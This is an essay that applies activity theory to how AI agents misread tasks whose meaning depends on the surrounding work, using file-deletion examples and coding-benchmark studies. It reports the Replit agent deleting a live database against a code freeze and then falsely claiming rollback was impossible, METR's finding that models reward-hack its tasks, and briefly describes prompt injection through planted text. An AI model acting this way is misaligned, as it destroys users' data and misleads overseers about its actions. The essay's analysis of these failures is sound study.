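# Specifying tasks for AI agents when meaning depends on the surrounding activity

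## Activity, action and operation in activity theory

Activity theory is a school of psychology that began in the Soviet Union in the 1920s. Researchers on human-computer interaction took it up from the mid-1980s. Its central idea is that a single step of human behaviour makes sense only within the larger activity it belongs to. Its best-known tool is a scheme of three levels (activity, action and operation) for describing how the step relates to the whole. The scheme has a new use now that people hand steps of their work to AI agents. An instruction to an agent usually names one step, but doing that step correctly depends on surrounding work that the instruction mostly leaves out.

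*Claude deleted my file* (Rowe, 2026) describes a typical small accident. Rowe asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to export a slide deck as a PDF into the folder that held the deck's plain text source. That folder already contained a PDF with the same name as the source file. Claude asked for permission, Rowe gave it, and the conversion script overwrote the old PDF, which was lost because it had no backup or version history. Rowe does not count this as a model error, because the agent did exactly what Rowe had authorised. Rowe calls the prompt clear in one place and ambiguous in another, and both descriptions seem fair.

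Claude was working there as an AI agent, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools (such as programs that read files or run commands) and reading the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permissions; United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* traces the word to recent engineering discussions. On larger jobs, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among subagents, as in Anthropic's research system. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent usually starts with a fresh context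 window and returns only its final message to the agent that called it. When a long run nearly fills the context window, the harness can replace the earlier history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from that. This is called compaction, and The Decoder lists it as a tactic in *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*.

### Motive, goal and conditions

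The three levels come from A. N. Leontiev, a student and co-worker of Lev Vygotsky, whose circle founded the school. Leontiev's *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* begins by criticizing the formula that dominated psychology at the time, in which a stimulus acts on a subject and the subject responds. Other psychologists had tried to repair the formula by adding the subject's internal state, but Leontiev thought this was inadequate. A hungry animal reacts to food differently from a well-fed one, just as damp soil takes a footprint and dry soil does not, but the formula still leaves out the person's own practical dealings with things. He therefore puts a middle term, activity, between the object and the subject, together with the goals, conditions and means that belong to it.

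For Leontiev, an activity is a whole course of doing that answers a need and aims at an object. The need alone is too vague to direct the activity. Hunger can get an animal onto its feet, as Leontiev notes, citing the physiologist Ivan Sechenov, but it doesn't direct the hunt. Direction comes when the need meets an object that could satisfy it, and Leontiev calls that object the activity's true motive. A motive in this unusual sense is the thing a person pursues, whether material or only imagined, and the person may be unaware of it. Leontiev holds that an activity that seems to have no motive has a hidden one.

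An action is a process aimed at a conscious goal, a result the person has in mind. According to Leontiev, the division of labour separates goals from motives. The two coincide while everyone in a group works directly on what everyone needs. Once the group splits up the work, some members produce intermediate results that don't themselves satisfy anyone's need. His example is a person who prepares fishing equipment. The motive is food and the goal is usable equipment, but the person may never fish with it, and may instead give it to others and receive part of the catch. The equipment leads to a meal through an arrangement among people, which can't be discovered by inspecting the equipment.

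Kari Kuutti, a Finnish researcher on computer-supported work, later borrowed another of Leontiev's examples, the people who beat the bushes in a hunting party. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Activity Theory as a potential framework for human-computer interaction research*, nobody can understand the beaters without looking at the hunt as a whole. A beater drives the game away, and an observer who saw only that would conclude that he did not want to eat it. Bertelsen and Bødker (2003), in *Activity Theory*, a textbook chapter on the theory's use in computing, add that goal and motive can differ in human activity but are always the same in animals.

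Goals and motives do not correspond one to one. Leontiev gives the example of a person who sets out to reach "point N" and gets there. The trip could have had quite different motives, and each would make it part of a different activity. A single motive can also lead a person to set very different goals. Someone who knows that a traveller meant to reach point N and did so still does not know what the trip was for. One might add that such an observer cannot tell whether the trip was a success.

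Operations are the ways of carrying out an action, and they depend on conditions. A person can think about a goal in the abstract but can reach it only in an actual situation, with the tools and materials available. Leontiev says that if the conditions change and the goal stays the same, only the operations change. For example, a person who wants to take something apart will cut in one case and saw in another. He therefore defines a task as a goal given in specific circumstances.

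By that definition, Rowe's prompt contained a goal but only part of a task. It specified a PDF in a certain folder but left out the circumstance that mattered, which was that an older PDF there had a clashing name. Rowe does not use activity theory, so this is an interpretation, but it would explain how the same prompt could look both clear and ambiguous. The goal was clear, but the way the file was converted, which would have been harmless in an empty folder, did not fit the actual folder.

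Leontiev admits that the account has a gap about where goals come from. He complains that psychologists had hardly studied the question because laboratory experimenters always give subjects a ready-made goal. In ordinary life people arrive at their goals slowly, by trying them out in action, and he cites Hegel for the view that nobody can determine their goal before they have begun to act.

### How a step changes level

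Leontiev says that his analysis brings out relations inside activity and does not break it up into elements, so actions are not smaller pieces of an activity, nor operations smaller pieces of actions. The same process is an activity when considered in relation to its motive and an action when considered in relation to its goal. If one mentally subtracts all the actions from an activity, nothing remains, so the activity cannot be a further item alongside them. The level also does not depend on how long the process takes. A two-second signature on a contract may be an action that someone has thought about for weeks, while an hour of driving may consist largely of operations.

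Kaptelinin's *Activity Theory*, a chapter explaining the Russian theory to computing researchers, gives two tests for telling the levels apart. An activity is separated from an action by whether its object attracts the person for its own sake or only as a means to something else. An action is separated from an operation by whether the person now does it automatically. Both tests are about the person, so a recording of the behaviour alone may not settle them. Nardi's *Activity Theory and Human-Computer Interaction* gives an example from a 1983 study of how people arrange their offices. Someone may put papers in a certain place to find them later or to be reminded by the sight of them. An observer sees the same movement in both cases, but the two purposes call for different software.

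Because the levels are relations, a step can move between them. Leontiev illustrates this with gear-shifting. For a learner, shifting gears is an action because it has its own goal and takes conscious attention. With practice, the driver absorbs it into a larger action, such as changing the car's speed, and no longer treats it as a separate goal. Shifting has then become an operation, and the experienced driver is hardly conscious of it while climbing a hill or stopping at a given place. Leontiev thinks that an operation sooner or later becomes the function of a machine, as shifting does in a car with an automatic gearbox.

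He finds the same consolidation in a child who first copies a text letter by letter, or even stroke by stroke, and later takes in whole words and sentences. Eye-movement recordings gave this some support, indicating that people write foreign words in much smaller units than words in their own language. At the upper levels, an activity can also lose its motive and survive as an action within another activity, and an action can acquire its own motivating force and become an activity.

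Breakdowns move a step in the opposite direction, from operation back to action. Bødker (1993), in *Re-framing research in human-computer interaction*, takes the term from Winograd and Flores and uses it for moments when something interrupts the work and the user has to work on the tool itself, which they had been using without noticing. Bertelsen and Bødker give the mild example of a keypad with a slightly unfamiliar layout, where a person who normally types a PIN without thinking has to stop and reconstruct it.

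Bødker's own evidence comes from a local branch of the Danish labour inspection service, where staff recorded inspections and correspondence in a database called VIRK. The researchers recorded more than four hours of video of people using it, and for selected episodes they charted what the user was attending to from moment to moment. In one episode, a secretary sets out to produce a report. Her attention moves quickly from the screen to the report itself, as it should when software works well as a tool. Then she has to enter search criteria, and VIRK offers no help with their form or content. Her attention starts jumping between the report, the report generator, the field she is trying to fill in and the written documentation, until some old examples help her continue. Bødker cautions that the demonstration itself may have caused some of these shifts, because the secretary was explaining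 the system to the researchers, and explaining a routine makes people attend to things they would otherwise do without thought. But the way she talked to herself suggested that at least some of the trouble was real.

Kaptelinin observes that when familiar conditions change, people often adapt automatically, without noticing. When something blocks a goal, they have to work out a new one, usually without much distress, and an outsider who knows the motive can often predict the new goal. When something frustrates the motive itself, people get upset and their behaviour becomes hard to predict. If this is right, a breakdown occurs only when automatic adjustment is no longer enough, and it is useful in that it makes the person who knows the step's purpose pay attention to the step again.

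### Why, what and how

Bertelsen and Bødker attach a question to each level, which is probably the easiest way to remember the scheme. They apply these questions to engineers who drew coloured Petri nets in a program called Design/CPN to check the communication protocols of alarm systems. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move from place to place according to fixed rules, and the tokens' positions represent the state of a system.

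| Level | What guides it | Question | In the engineers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A motive, which may or may not be conscious | Why? | Making good alarm systems, and in the end building and selling them |
| Action | A conscious goal | What? | Building and verifying alarm protocols by constructing nets |
| Operation | The conditions of the action, normally without conscious thought | How? | Adding places and transitions, moving arcs, pulling down menus |

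Students used the same program in university courses, and comparing them with engineers shows that the bottom row determines little about the rows above it. A student and an engineer may both move an arc, but the student does it to learn how nets work, while the engineer does it because colleagues agreed in a meeting to change the protocol. For the student, moving the arc is also still a small goal that takes attention, whereas one experienced user whom the researchers filmed kept tidying the layout of a net while explaining something else on the screen.

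Leontiev treated human activity as thoroughly social, but his three levels mostly trace what one person does up to the motive behind it. In 1987 Yrjö Engeström, a Finnish researcher on learning and work, extended the analysis to the other people involved. His diagram of an activity system, which Bertelsen and Bødker reproduce, is a triangle in which a subject uses instruments to work on an object, and a community, its rules and its division of labour also shape the work. A change in one of these unsettles the others, and Engeström regarded the resulting tensions, within a system and between neighbouring systems, as what makes people learn and practices change. The labour inspectorate's database, VIRK, is a fair example of such a tension. Management used it to check that letters were answered on time, and it worked fairly well for this purpose. The inspectors and secretaries wanted an overview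 of their own cases and a place for informal notes, but Bødker found that the system served them poorly because the contents of the cases were almost absent from it. Whether a database entry was good therefore depended on whose work one was considering.

### The theory's entry into human-computer interaction

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Scandinavian researchers studied the arrival of computers in workplaces together with the employees affected, and came to distrust written descriptions of tasks. When personal computers spread, these researchers looked for help in the young field of human-computer interaction, which was largely American and drew on cognitive science. That field treated the person and the computer as two information processors, each taking the other's output as its input. Kaptelinin objects that this loop is closed. People use computers for a purpose beyond the computer,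 and the model has no good place for that purpose.

Susanne Bødker offered an alternative in her dissertation. *Through the Interface* argues that users work through an application on something else, such as a letter or a case file, rather than on the application itself. Kaptelinin credits her as the first Western researcher to present activity theory to the field. Kuutti (1991), in *The Concept of Activity as a Basic Unit of Analysis*, then proposed activity as the unit for studying cooperative work with computers, because researchers needed a unit between the individual and the organisation, and "team" and "group" were too weak for serious analysis. In the mid-1990s Bonnie Nardi collected this circle's work in *Context and Consciousness*, an edited book that did much to make the theory known to English-speaking designers.

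Activity theorists mainly criticised task analysis, which breaks a job down into a sequence of steps and designs software to fit them. In Nardi's summary, Liam Bannon and Bødker had argued in 1991 that such sequences pay little attention to the tacit knowledge and fluency involved in skilled work. They similarly complained that user modelling might record whether a user was a novice or an expert but recorded little about the situation or the work. Lucy Suchman's critique of plans, from 1987, dates from the same period. Activity theorists did not object to hierarchies as such. The best-known hierarchy of the time was GOMS, a method from Card, Moran and Newell that describes a task by its goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Nardi concedes that GOMS superficially resembles activity theory's hierarchy, but says GOMS assumes that a step stays at its level, whereas in activity theory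 it can move to another. According to AcaWiki's account of his chapter, Kuutti complained that the field had concentrated on supporting operations, or on helping actions turn into operations, and had paid little attention to higher levels.

Proponents of activity theory disagree about how much it can do. Nardi calls it a descriptive tool rather than a strongly predictive theory, and reports that a major American journal rejected a set of papers on it because the theory was hard to learn and its benefits had yet to appear in empirical studies. Kaptelinin hoped it would eventually produce predictive models. A quarter of a century after first describing the structure, Leontiev found his description too abstract, although he thought the abstraction made it a good starting point. Treating the theory as descriptive seems safer, because an analyst can use the three questions to decide what to find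 out about a step but has to find the answers by other means.

AI agents raise a further difficulty that none of these writers had reason to consider. Activity theorists insist on an asymmetry between people and things. Only humans have motives and consciousness, as Nardi puts it, and artifacts mediate between people and the objects of their work. Leontiev accordingly says that a man who solves a problem with a calculator is still the one acting, and that the machine's operations carry out his action. His only exception is a "crazy" machine that has escaped human control. Unlike a calculator, an AI agent has to choose what to do next. It receives a goal in words and sets intermediate goals on the way to it, and for Leontiev the pursuit of a goal was the mark of an action. An analysis of the work can leave open whether an agent has goals in his full sense, which requires them to be conscious.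 The work meets the user's need, so the activity is the user's, and whether an agent's step counts as an action or an operation depends on its place in that activity. Losing the old PDF was never anyone's goal, but within Rowe's work it was part of how the new one was made.

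## How an operation can be correct locally and wrong for the activity

Rowe's lost PDF is an example of a more general problem. An agent can do what someone asked and still damage the work the step was for. Activity theory has no settled name for such a step. In this report, a "detached operation" is a step that passes every check available where the agent does it but does not serve the activity it belongs to.

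A check is available if the agent could run it at that point using the instruction, the rest of its context window, and the files, tools and permissions it has. Asking a person does not count, because the answer would bring in information from elsewhere. An operation serves the activity if it helps towards the activity's motive; reaching the goal of the step is not enough. Whether an operation is detached depends on what the agent can reach, so the same deletion can be a detached operation for a subagent that sees one folder and a plain mistake for an orchestrator that has read all the correspondence. Rowe's accident narrowly misses the definition, because a listing of the folder would have shown the older PDF.

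### One deletion in two activities

Suppose that in March a web-hosting company's server is running out of disk space, and an engineer tells an agent to delete all log files more than ninety days old. These files record what programs did and when, and nobody reads the old ones. The agent deletes them without error. In September the disk is nearly full again, and the engineer repeats the instruction word for word. By then a customer has claimed compensation for an outage in May, and the old logs are the only record of when the service stopped and came back. The agent again deletes the files without error, but this time it destroys the evidence needed to assess the claim.

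| Check | March, routine maintenance | September, with the claim open |
|---|---|---|
| Every deleted file matches the instruction | Passes | Passes |
| The agent has permission to delete the files | Passes | Passes |
| No running program has the files open | Passes | Passes |
| The command finishes without an error | Passes | Passes |
| The disk has more free space afterwards | Passes | Passes |
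| Nobody in the company still needs the files | Passes | Fails |

An agent working on the server can run every check in the table except the last. The two months differ because only one has a claim that these files bear on. That information may be in a lawyer's email or a colleague's memory, but it isn't in the files, because a line that gives the time of a crash reads the same whether or not anyone is arguing about the crash. Leontiev argues in *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* that an object is a tool or a goal only within a system of human activity, and the same seems to be true of evidence.

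The September deletion achieves its goal of freeing the disk, but it doesn't serve the purpose of maintenance. The company maintains its servers in order to run its business, and answering the claim is now part of running the business. It is easier to argue that a step serves one activity and merely harms another when the two activities belong to people with different interests, such as the managers and inspectors who wanted different things from the VIRK database. They would first have to settle whose activity the step should serve.

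### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the example has four steps, and the last should follow from the others.

1. One action can serve different activities.
2. Which operations are right depends on the activity served.
3. An instruction usually states only the action.
4. So an agent that has only the instruction can pass every local check and fail the activity.

Leontiev supports the claim that one action can serve different activities only with the trip to "point N", which he calls a clumsy illustration. He hardly needs more, because the claim nearly follows from his definitions of action and activity. A critic could still object, describing the actions more finely, that freeing a disk and destroying evidence are two different actions. That is a reasonable way to describe September in hindsight, but the engineer's instruction specified only the coarser action, and the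 agent had to work from it.

An agent's step can belong to an activity even though an activity needs a motive and a machine has none. The motive can come from the engineer and the company, as in Leontiev's remark about the calculator. The September agent is also not one of his "crazy" machines. Its deletion completely carries out the engineer's action, which is why the failure is so hard to spot from the server.

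The claim that operations depend on the activity is less secure, at least as a reading of Leontiev. He ties operations to the conditions in which someone pursues a goal, and says little about motives at that level. But operations can still be connected to the activity, because it determines which of the countless circumstances around a step count as conditions. The customer's claim matters to the deletion only because the company has to answer it. Even then, only some operations depend on the activity. Whether a temperature has been converted correctly from Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, doesn't depend on what the conversion is for.

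In programming, whether an operation is correct can depend on the activity around it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, wrote its tasks and grading criteria. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, through which a program should print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently sent the first through the new function and the rest straight to the standard error stream, where the function itself writes. The user sees the same text either way, so the patch works for someone who wants to run the program today. It still fails the grading criteria, because the people maintaining the program could later change where the function writes, and the remaining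 lines would still go to the old place.

The evidence is mixed on whether instructions usually state only the action. In a review of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI supports this premise by pointing out that issues in open-source projects (written requests to fix or add something) came out of human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so they do not always make clean, isolated tasks. But many agents now receive standing instructions along with the request. The FrontierCode prompts, for example, add a project's rules on testing and style to a deliberately short description of the task. Rules about style, though, do little to explain what the work is for. The premise may well be right, but "usually" is an estimate.

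The conclusion follows from very few assumptions about how agents think. If two situations give an agent exactly the same information but call for different steps, the agent will sometimes be wrong, because it will do the same thing in both or choose between options with the same odds. Greater skill won't help unless it leads the agent to find out more or to choose a step that suits both situations, such as moving the old logs to cheap storage instead of deleting them. The conclusion is only that such errors can happen. Real agents rarely have only the instruction. They can search files, and they know in a general way that companies sometimes have to keep records.

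A standing complaint about activity theory is that it describes but does not predict. In *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, Halverson (2002) lists four things that researchers on computer-supported cooperative work need from a theory: the power to describe a setting, the rhetorical power that comes from naming its parts well, the power to support inferences (including predictions about what a change will do), and usefulness in design. She works with a different theory, distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools process information as one system. She credits activity theory with describing well and, above all, with naming things well. She also compares theories to dark glasses, which make some objects sharper and others fainter.

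A review by proponents of activity theory gives the complaint some support. *Making HCI Theory Work* (Clemmensen, Kaptelinin and Nardi, 2016) started with 416 publications in human-computer interaction that used the term "activity theory" and kept the 109 that made substantial use of the theory. It found five uses: examining the theory itself, working out requirements for new theoretical tools, developing new concepts, guiding empirical analyses, and producing design examples and guidelines. Predicting an outcome and then checking the prediction is not one of them. The paper concludes, more favourably, that researchers in the field have adapted and developed the theory as well as borrowing it.

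The complaint seems fair, but it does little to weaken the argument about agents. That argument rests on the fact that identical information leads to identical behaviour, and activity theory supplies names for the missing information. The argument can also be tested. If only the purpose changes, and the instruction and surroundings stay the same, the agent's behaviour should stay the same while its value to the user changes. Neither the argument nor the theory can establish how often agents produce detached operations in real work, so that has to be measured.

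### Failures that look similar

Small changes to the log-file example would produce different failures with different remedies. If the engineer had written "delete the old logs", the agent might have taken "old" to mean thirty days when the engineer meant ninety. A more precise instruction would fix that ambiguity. The actual instruction had only one reading, and the September deletion complied with it. If the agent had written a sloppy search pattern and deleted the customer database along with the logs, the failure would have been incompetence, and a check on the server would have caught it.

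Deliberately gaming a score also differs from a detached operation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were increasingly trying to "cheat" on its tasks to get impossibly high scores, a behaviour known as reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded for freeing disk space might delete anything large, whatever the engineer had asked for. That agent is pursuing the check itself, whereas an agent performing a detached operation may be trying to do exactly what the user wanted, and the checks pass because the step really does meet them.

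Agents can also obey injected instructions, which are text that an outsider plants in a web page or file, hoping the agent will treat it as a command. If a line in one of the logs had read like an order to wipe the disk and the agent had complied, that step would have served the outsider's purpose, but no outsider influenced the agent in September.

### Missing context and unused context

A harder distinction is between context the agent did not have and context it had but failed to use. An operation is detached only when the context was missing, because an agent that overlooks a rule in its own context window could have checked the operation against that rule. The best-known accident of this type, the loss of a database on the Replit platform in July 2025, involved both.

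Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions named `replit.md` already required the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change beforehand. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

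The context about the freeze was available, and the agent could have checked whether it had permission and found that it did not. So in that respect the deletion was not a detached operation. If anything, it was closer to Leontiev's "crazy" machine, since it realised no goal that Lemkin had at the time.

The user, at least, was also missing other context. Replit at that time used one database for preview, testing and production, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. The agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command developers commonly set up to make a database's structure match their code. This is routine on a disposable test copy but can be ruinous on live data. Without the freeze, the case would have looked much like the September deletion, in which an ordinary step went wrong because of a fact about its surroundings. It is unclear whether the agent could have discovered that the database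 was shared. SaaStr also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he then recovered the data.

The reasons for the deletion remain uncertain. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw a database that appeared empty. This is weak evidence of what happened, because the agent gave the explanation afterwards, only when Lemkin questioned it, and had just been wrong about the backups. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. According to heise online, the app was a demonstration but the data was real, and Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

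When an agent lacks context, supplying it may be enough to fix the problem. Here the rule was already in a file and Lemkin had repeated it eleven times, so a twelfth warning probably would not have helped. Replit instead began to separate development databases from production ones, so that the same command would destroy only test data. It also announced a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risk to live code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

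### Code that passes its tests

Individual accidents cannot show how often a step passes its checks but fails its purpose. The best numbers come from studies of programming, where the local check is an automated test and the activity is maintaining a shared codebase. None of these studies uses activity theory, so applying its terms to them is an interpretation.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted each issue without seeing the tests written by the original human author. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results by hand as pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can merge or send back) and judged that none was fit to merge as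 it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four.

The agent found the human solution online in several runs, but METR excluded them, so gaming does not explain the result. Missing context is also an unlikely explanation. METR read all 18 issues and concluded that they required no private knowledge, since both projects hold discussions in public and document their rules well. The sample is small, and METR's own staff did the judging. The projects also have unusually high standards, so a less strict project might have accepted more of the agent's work.

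METR (2026) answered some of these doubts with a larger study. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 pull requests by AI agents on 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR expressed the agents' results as a share of that baseline. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent code that passed the benchmark's tests, and the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

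Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. These are ordinary errors that the tests missed, and they reveal little about purpose. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which is closer to a step that reaches its goal without serving the upkeep of the project. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. If maintainers also reject about a third of the baseline changes, which their own projects once accepted, then insiders do not fully agree on what the activity requires, or their view of it changes over time.

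Newer models do better on tasks of this kind. FrontierCode, the source of the `LOG_WARNING()` example, has 150 tasks from 36 projects, and a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would reject it for failing. When Lu and colleagues published it in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, according to LLM Reference, Cognition's own data showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the 100-task set. These results are only loosely comparable because the later one comes from a revised version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to runs caught consulting sources that contain the solution, and Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0. The scores are weighted averages over many criteria, so they don't measure the share of patches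 that a maintainer would merge.

Even a rough improvement suggests that much of the gap came from context the agents had and did not use. A better model can read the same repository more carefully, but it can only guess at a fact that is not there. These benchmarks could hardly show the effect of missing context, because their designers remove tasks that depend on it. Lu and colleagues consider a benchmark defective if a task tests for behaviour found in neither the instruction nor the code. The September deletion would have failed that review, since the agent could not have learned about the customer's claim from anything on the server.

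## How much of an activity can be written down in advance

The obvious way to prevent a detached operation is to write a fuller instruction. The engineer in the log-file example could have added "unless a customer has a claim open", which would have given the agent a reason to stop and find out. But the engineer would have had to think of claims beforehand, and perhaps also of tax audits, security investigations and a colleague's unfinished study of crashes. A 1980s study of a photocopier gave researchers a reason to doubt that anyone could finish such a list.

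### A photocopier that guessed its user's plan

For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using a large office photocopier for the first time. The work was her thesis, and it became a book in 1987. Users had complained that the machine was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman first spent about twenty hours watching newcomers struggle with it in offices, but she ended up as confused as they were, so she turned to video.

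The copier in the study was connected to a computer running an "expert help system", intended to coach the user roughly as a person would. The program first displayed questions about the originals and the copies wanted. It turned the answers into a job specification, looked up the plan for that type of job, and displayed it as instructions, one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen always required an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or selecting "Start". When a sensor registered the change, the next screen appeared. The design assumed that anyone following the instructions was following the plan, so the program could use each detected change to work out how far the user had got.

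The program chose each instruction by working backwards from the final step until it found a requirement the user had not yet met. This often worked well. Two users who decided to repeat a job with a smaller page size did not have to reread the instructions for opening the machine and positioning the page, because the cover was already closed.

Later in the session, the same method failed these two users. To copy a bound document, they first had to make an unbound master copy. They had made one, found the pages of the finished copies in the wrong order, and started again. They did not change the job description because they thought they were still copying a bound document, so the program instructed them to open the machine and copy the book again. They waited, then lifted the document handler and put it down, hoping the machine would register that they were done. Finally one of them suggested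 changing the answer to whether the document was bound. "Not anymore," said the other. Their description still fit the job as a whole, but no longer fit the step they had reached.

The clearest misreading involved two people who wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. Older copiers took one page at a time, but this one needed the whole stack, and the instructions on the screen were to load all the originals. They put in only the first page, pressed Start and got four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. The screen showed that the copies had been made, and she took this as a yes. She replaced page one with page two. The program, however, required an empty tray before it could finish the job, so the instruction to remove the original appeared again. She read this as a description of what she had just done and waited for the machine to copy page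 two, which it could not do until she took the page out.

Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have understood what her question meant, but the program had no access to the question. One sheet in the tray satisfied its check as well as a full stack would have. The print run was a detached operation, though Suchman does not use the term, because it passed every check the copier could make but was useless to someone who wanted whole documents. Suchman concedes that a designer could add a test for a single sheet, but argues that observers learned what the users intended from their talk, and that any such test is a substitute for hearing that talk.

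Her evidence explains well how such misunderstandings arise, but it can't show how common they are, because it consists of selected exchanges with one machine and she does not count how often each kind of trouble occurred.

### Why explanations need explaining

The copier's designers held the view, then standard in artificial intelligence, that people act by carrying out plans they already have in their heads. Suchman contrasts this view with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's account of navigators in Truk (now Chuuk), Micronesia. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A Trukese navigator starts with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that everyone acts essentially as the Trukese navigator does, including people who have a plan.

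In her account, a plan is a resource for action and does not control it. People use it to think ahead and later to explain what they did, but it leaves out most of what they do in between. She compares instructions to a shopping list, which settles what should end up in the basket but not which aisle to visit first or how to choose between two brands. The copier was an exception because its plan did determine what the machine did, and users had to work out what that plan was.

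Suchman argues that a second set of instructions explaining the first would not supply all the missing detail. She draws on an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave his students. They had to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more accuracy and clarity he demanded, the more laborious the task became. They gave up when he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written. Suchman thinks persisting would not have helped, because each explanation also depended on things it left unsaid, so writing it created more to explain.

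This argument about completeness is persuasive, but completeness is a very high standard. People who give real instructions rely on a sensible reader all the time, which Garfinkel's students were not allowed to do. An instruction can leave out whatever the reader can find out by looking. Suchman quotes one secretary asking whether another will be there for ten minutes, and the other telling her to go and take her break. It would be hard to write a general rule that produced this answer, but someone who worked in that office did not need one.

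If Suchman is right, someone instructing an agent will at some point gain more from being able to notice and correct problems than from adding more instructions. She cites Julie Burke's 1982 study of people learning to assemble a toy water pump as some support for this. Instructors who could not interact with the learner tended to describe everything at length, apparently to prevent problems. Those who worked face to face said little at first, then watched to see whether it was enough. Being able to respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructor spoke or wrote.

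The Scandinavian workplace researchers had come to a similar view. Bertelsen and Bødker cite Ehn and Kyng's 1984 work on how much explicit task descriptions left out about what people did and the conditions they did it in. The Petri net engineers Bertelsen and Bødker describe rarely built a net from scratch, though a description of their job would naturally begin with that step. They took over nets from one another and adjusted them using notes from reviews and meetings. These were professionals doing their own work, so inexperience can't explain the gap between description and practice, though it might for Suchman's beginners. The Scandinavian projects responded by bringing workers into the design process.

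So far the difficulty has been that people know what they want but cannot write all of it down. Leontiev's view that people arrive at goals partly by acting makes the problem worse, because some of what a full specification should contain does not exist yet. Suchman similarly argues that people often recognise a goal only when they come across a result they like, and then describe their earlier actions as having aimed at it. For example, someone who asks an agent for a chart may discover from the first draft that a table would be better. On this view, a user should treat early instructions as provisional, and a very detailed instruction may only commit the agent more firmly to the wrong goal.

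### Two replies to Suchman

Planning researchers knew that plans go wrong. Suchman describes Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, whose planning program worked backwards from a goal to find a path. A second program kept a running estimate of how far the robot might have strayed from its calculated position, and triggered a camera reading when the estimate grew too large. NOAH, a later system for guiding an apprentice through repairs, asked after each step whether the person had completed it. So a defender of planning could reasonably argue that bad plans can be fixed by improving them and adding more checks.

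Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, made the general case for this side. They defended symbol systems, which manipulate explicit representations, against the charge that such systems cannot account for how people deal with a changing world. They described their opponents as claiming that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. Some may have thought so, but Suchman treats plans as part of practical action and denies only that they generate it. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied to Vera and Simon that the symbols people write and read are a different kind of thing from the structures and processes in their brains.

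Much of this dispute is about human psychology, and someone instructing an agent does not need to settle it. Vera and Simon's side would advise improving the representation by stating the goal, the conditions under which each step is safe, and the signs that should prompt a new plan. That works for hazards somebody has foreseen. A rule against deleting records under a legal hold would have saved the September logs, provided the agent could look up which records were under a hold.

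Activity theorists had a different complaint about situated action, the approach associated with Suchman. Nardi's chapter *Studying Context* compares it with activity theory and distributed cognition. According to *Nardi (1995) thoughts and summary* (2005), a blog review, Nardi values the reminder that things change from moment to moment but doubts that anyone can build a general theory on it. The course notes *compare and contrast* record her objections that situated action misses what spans individual situations and ignores the subjective. A lasting motive, such as the one behind Leontiev's trip to "point N", both spans situations and is subjective.

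The criticism fits Suchman's study better than her theory. The Trukese navigator she describes has an objective that lasts the whole voyage. But she assigned her subjects their copying tasks, so they had no reasons of their own for wanting the copies, and the tapes could not have shown any. Leontiev had complained that laboratory psychologists, too, gave people ready-made goals. Nardi's position implies that instructions to an agent should include what the work is for, because the purpose often stays the same when the circumstances change.

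### What a language model can read

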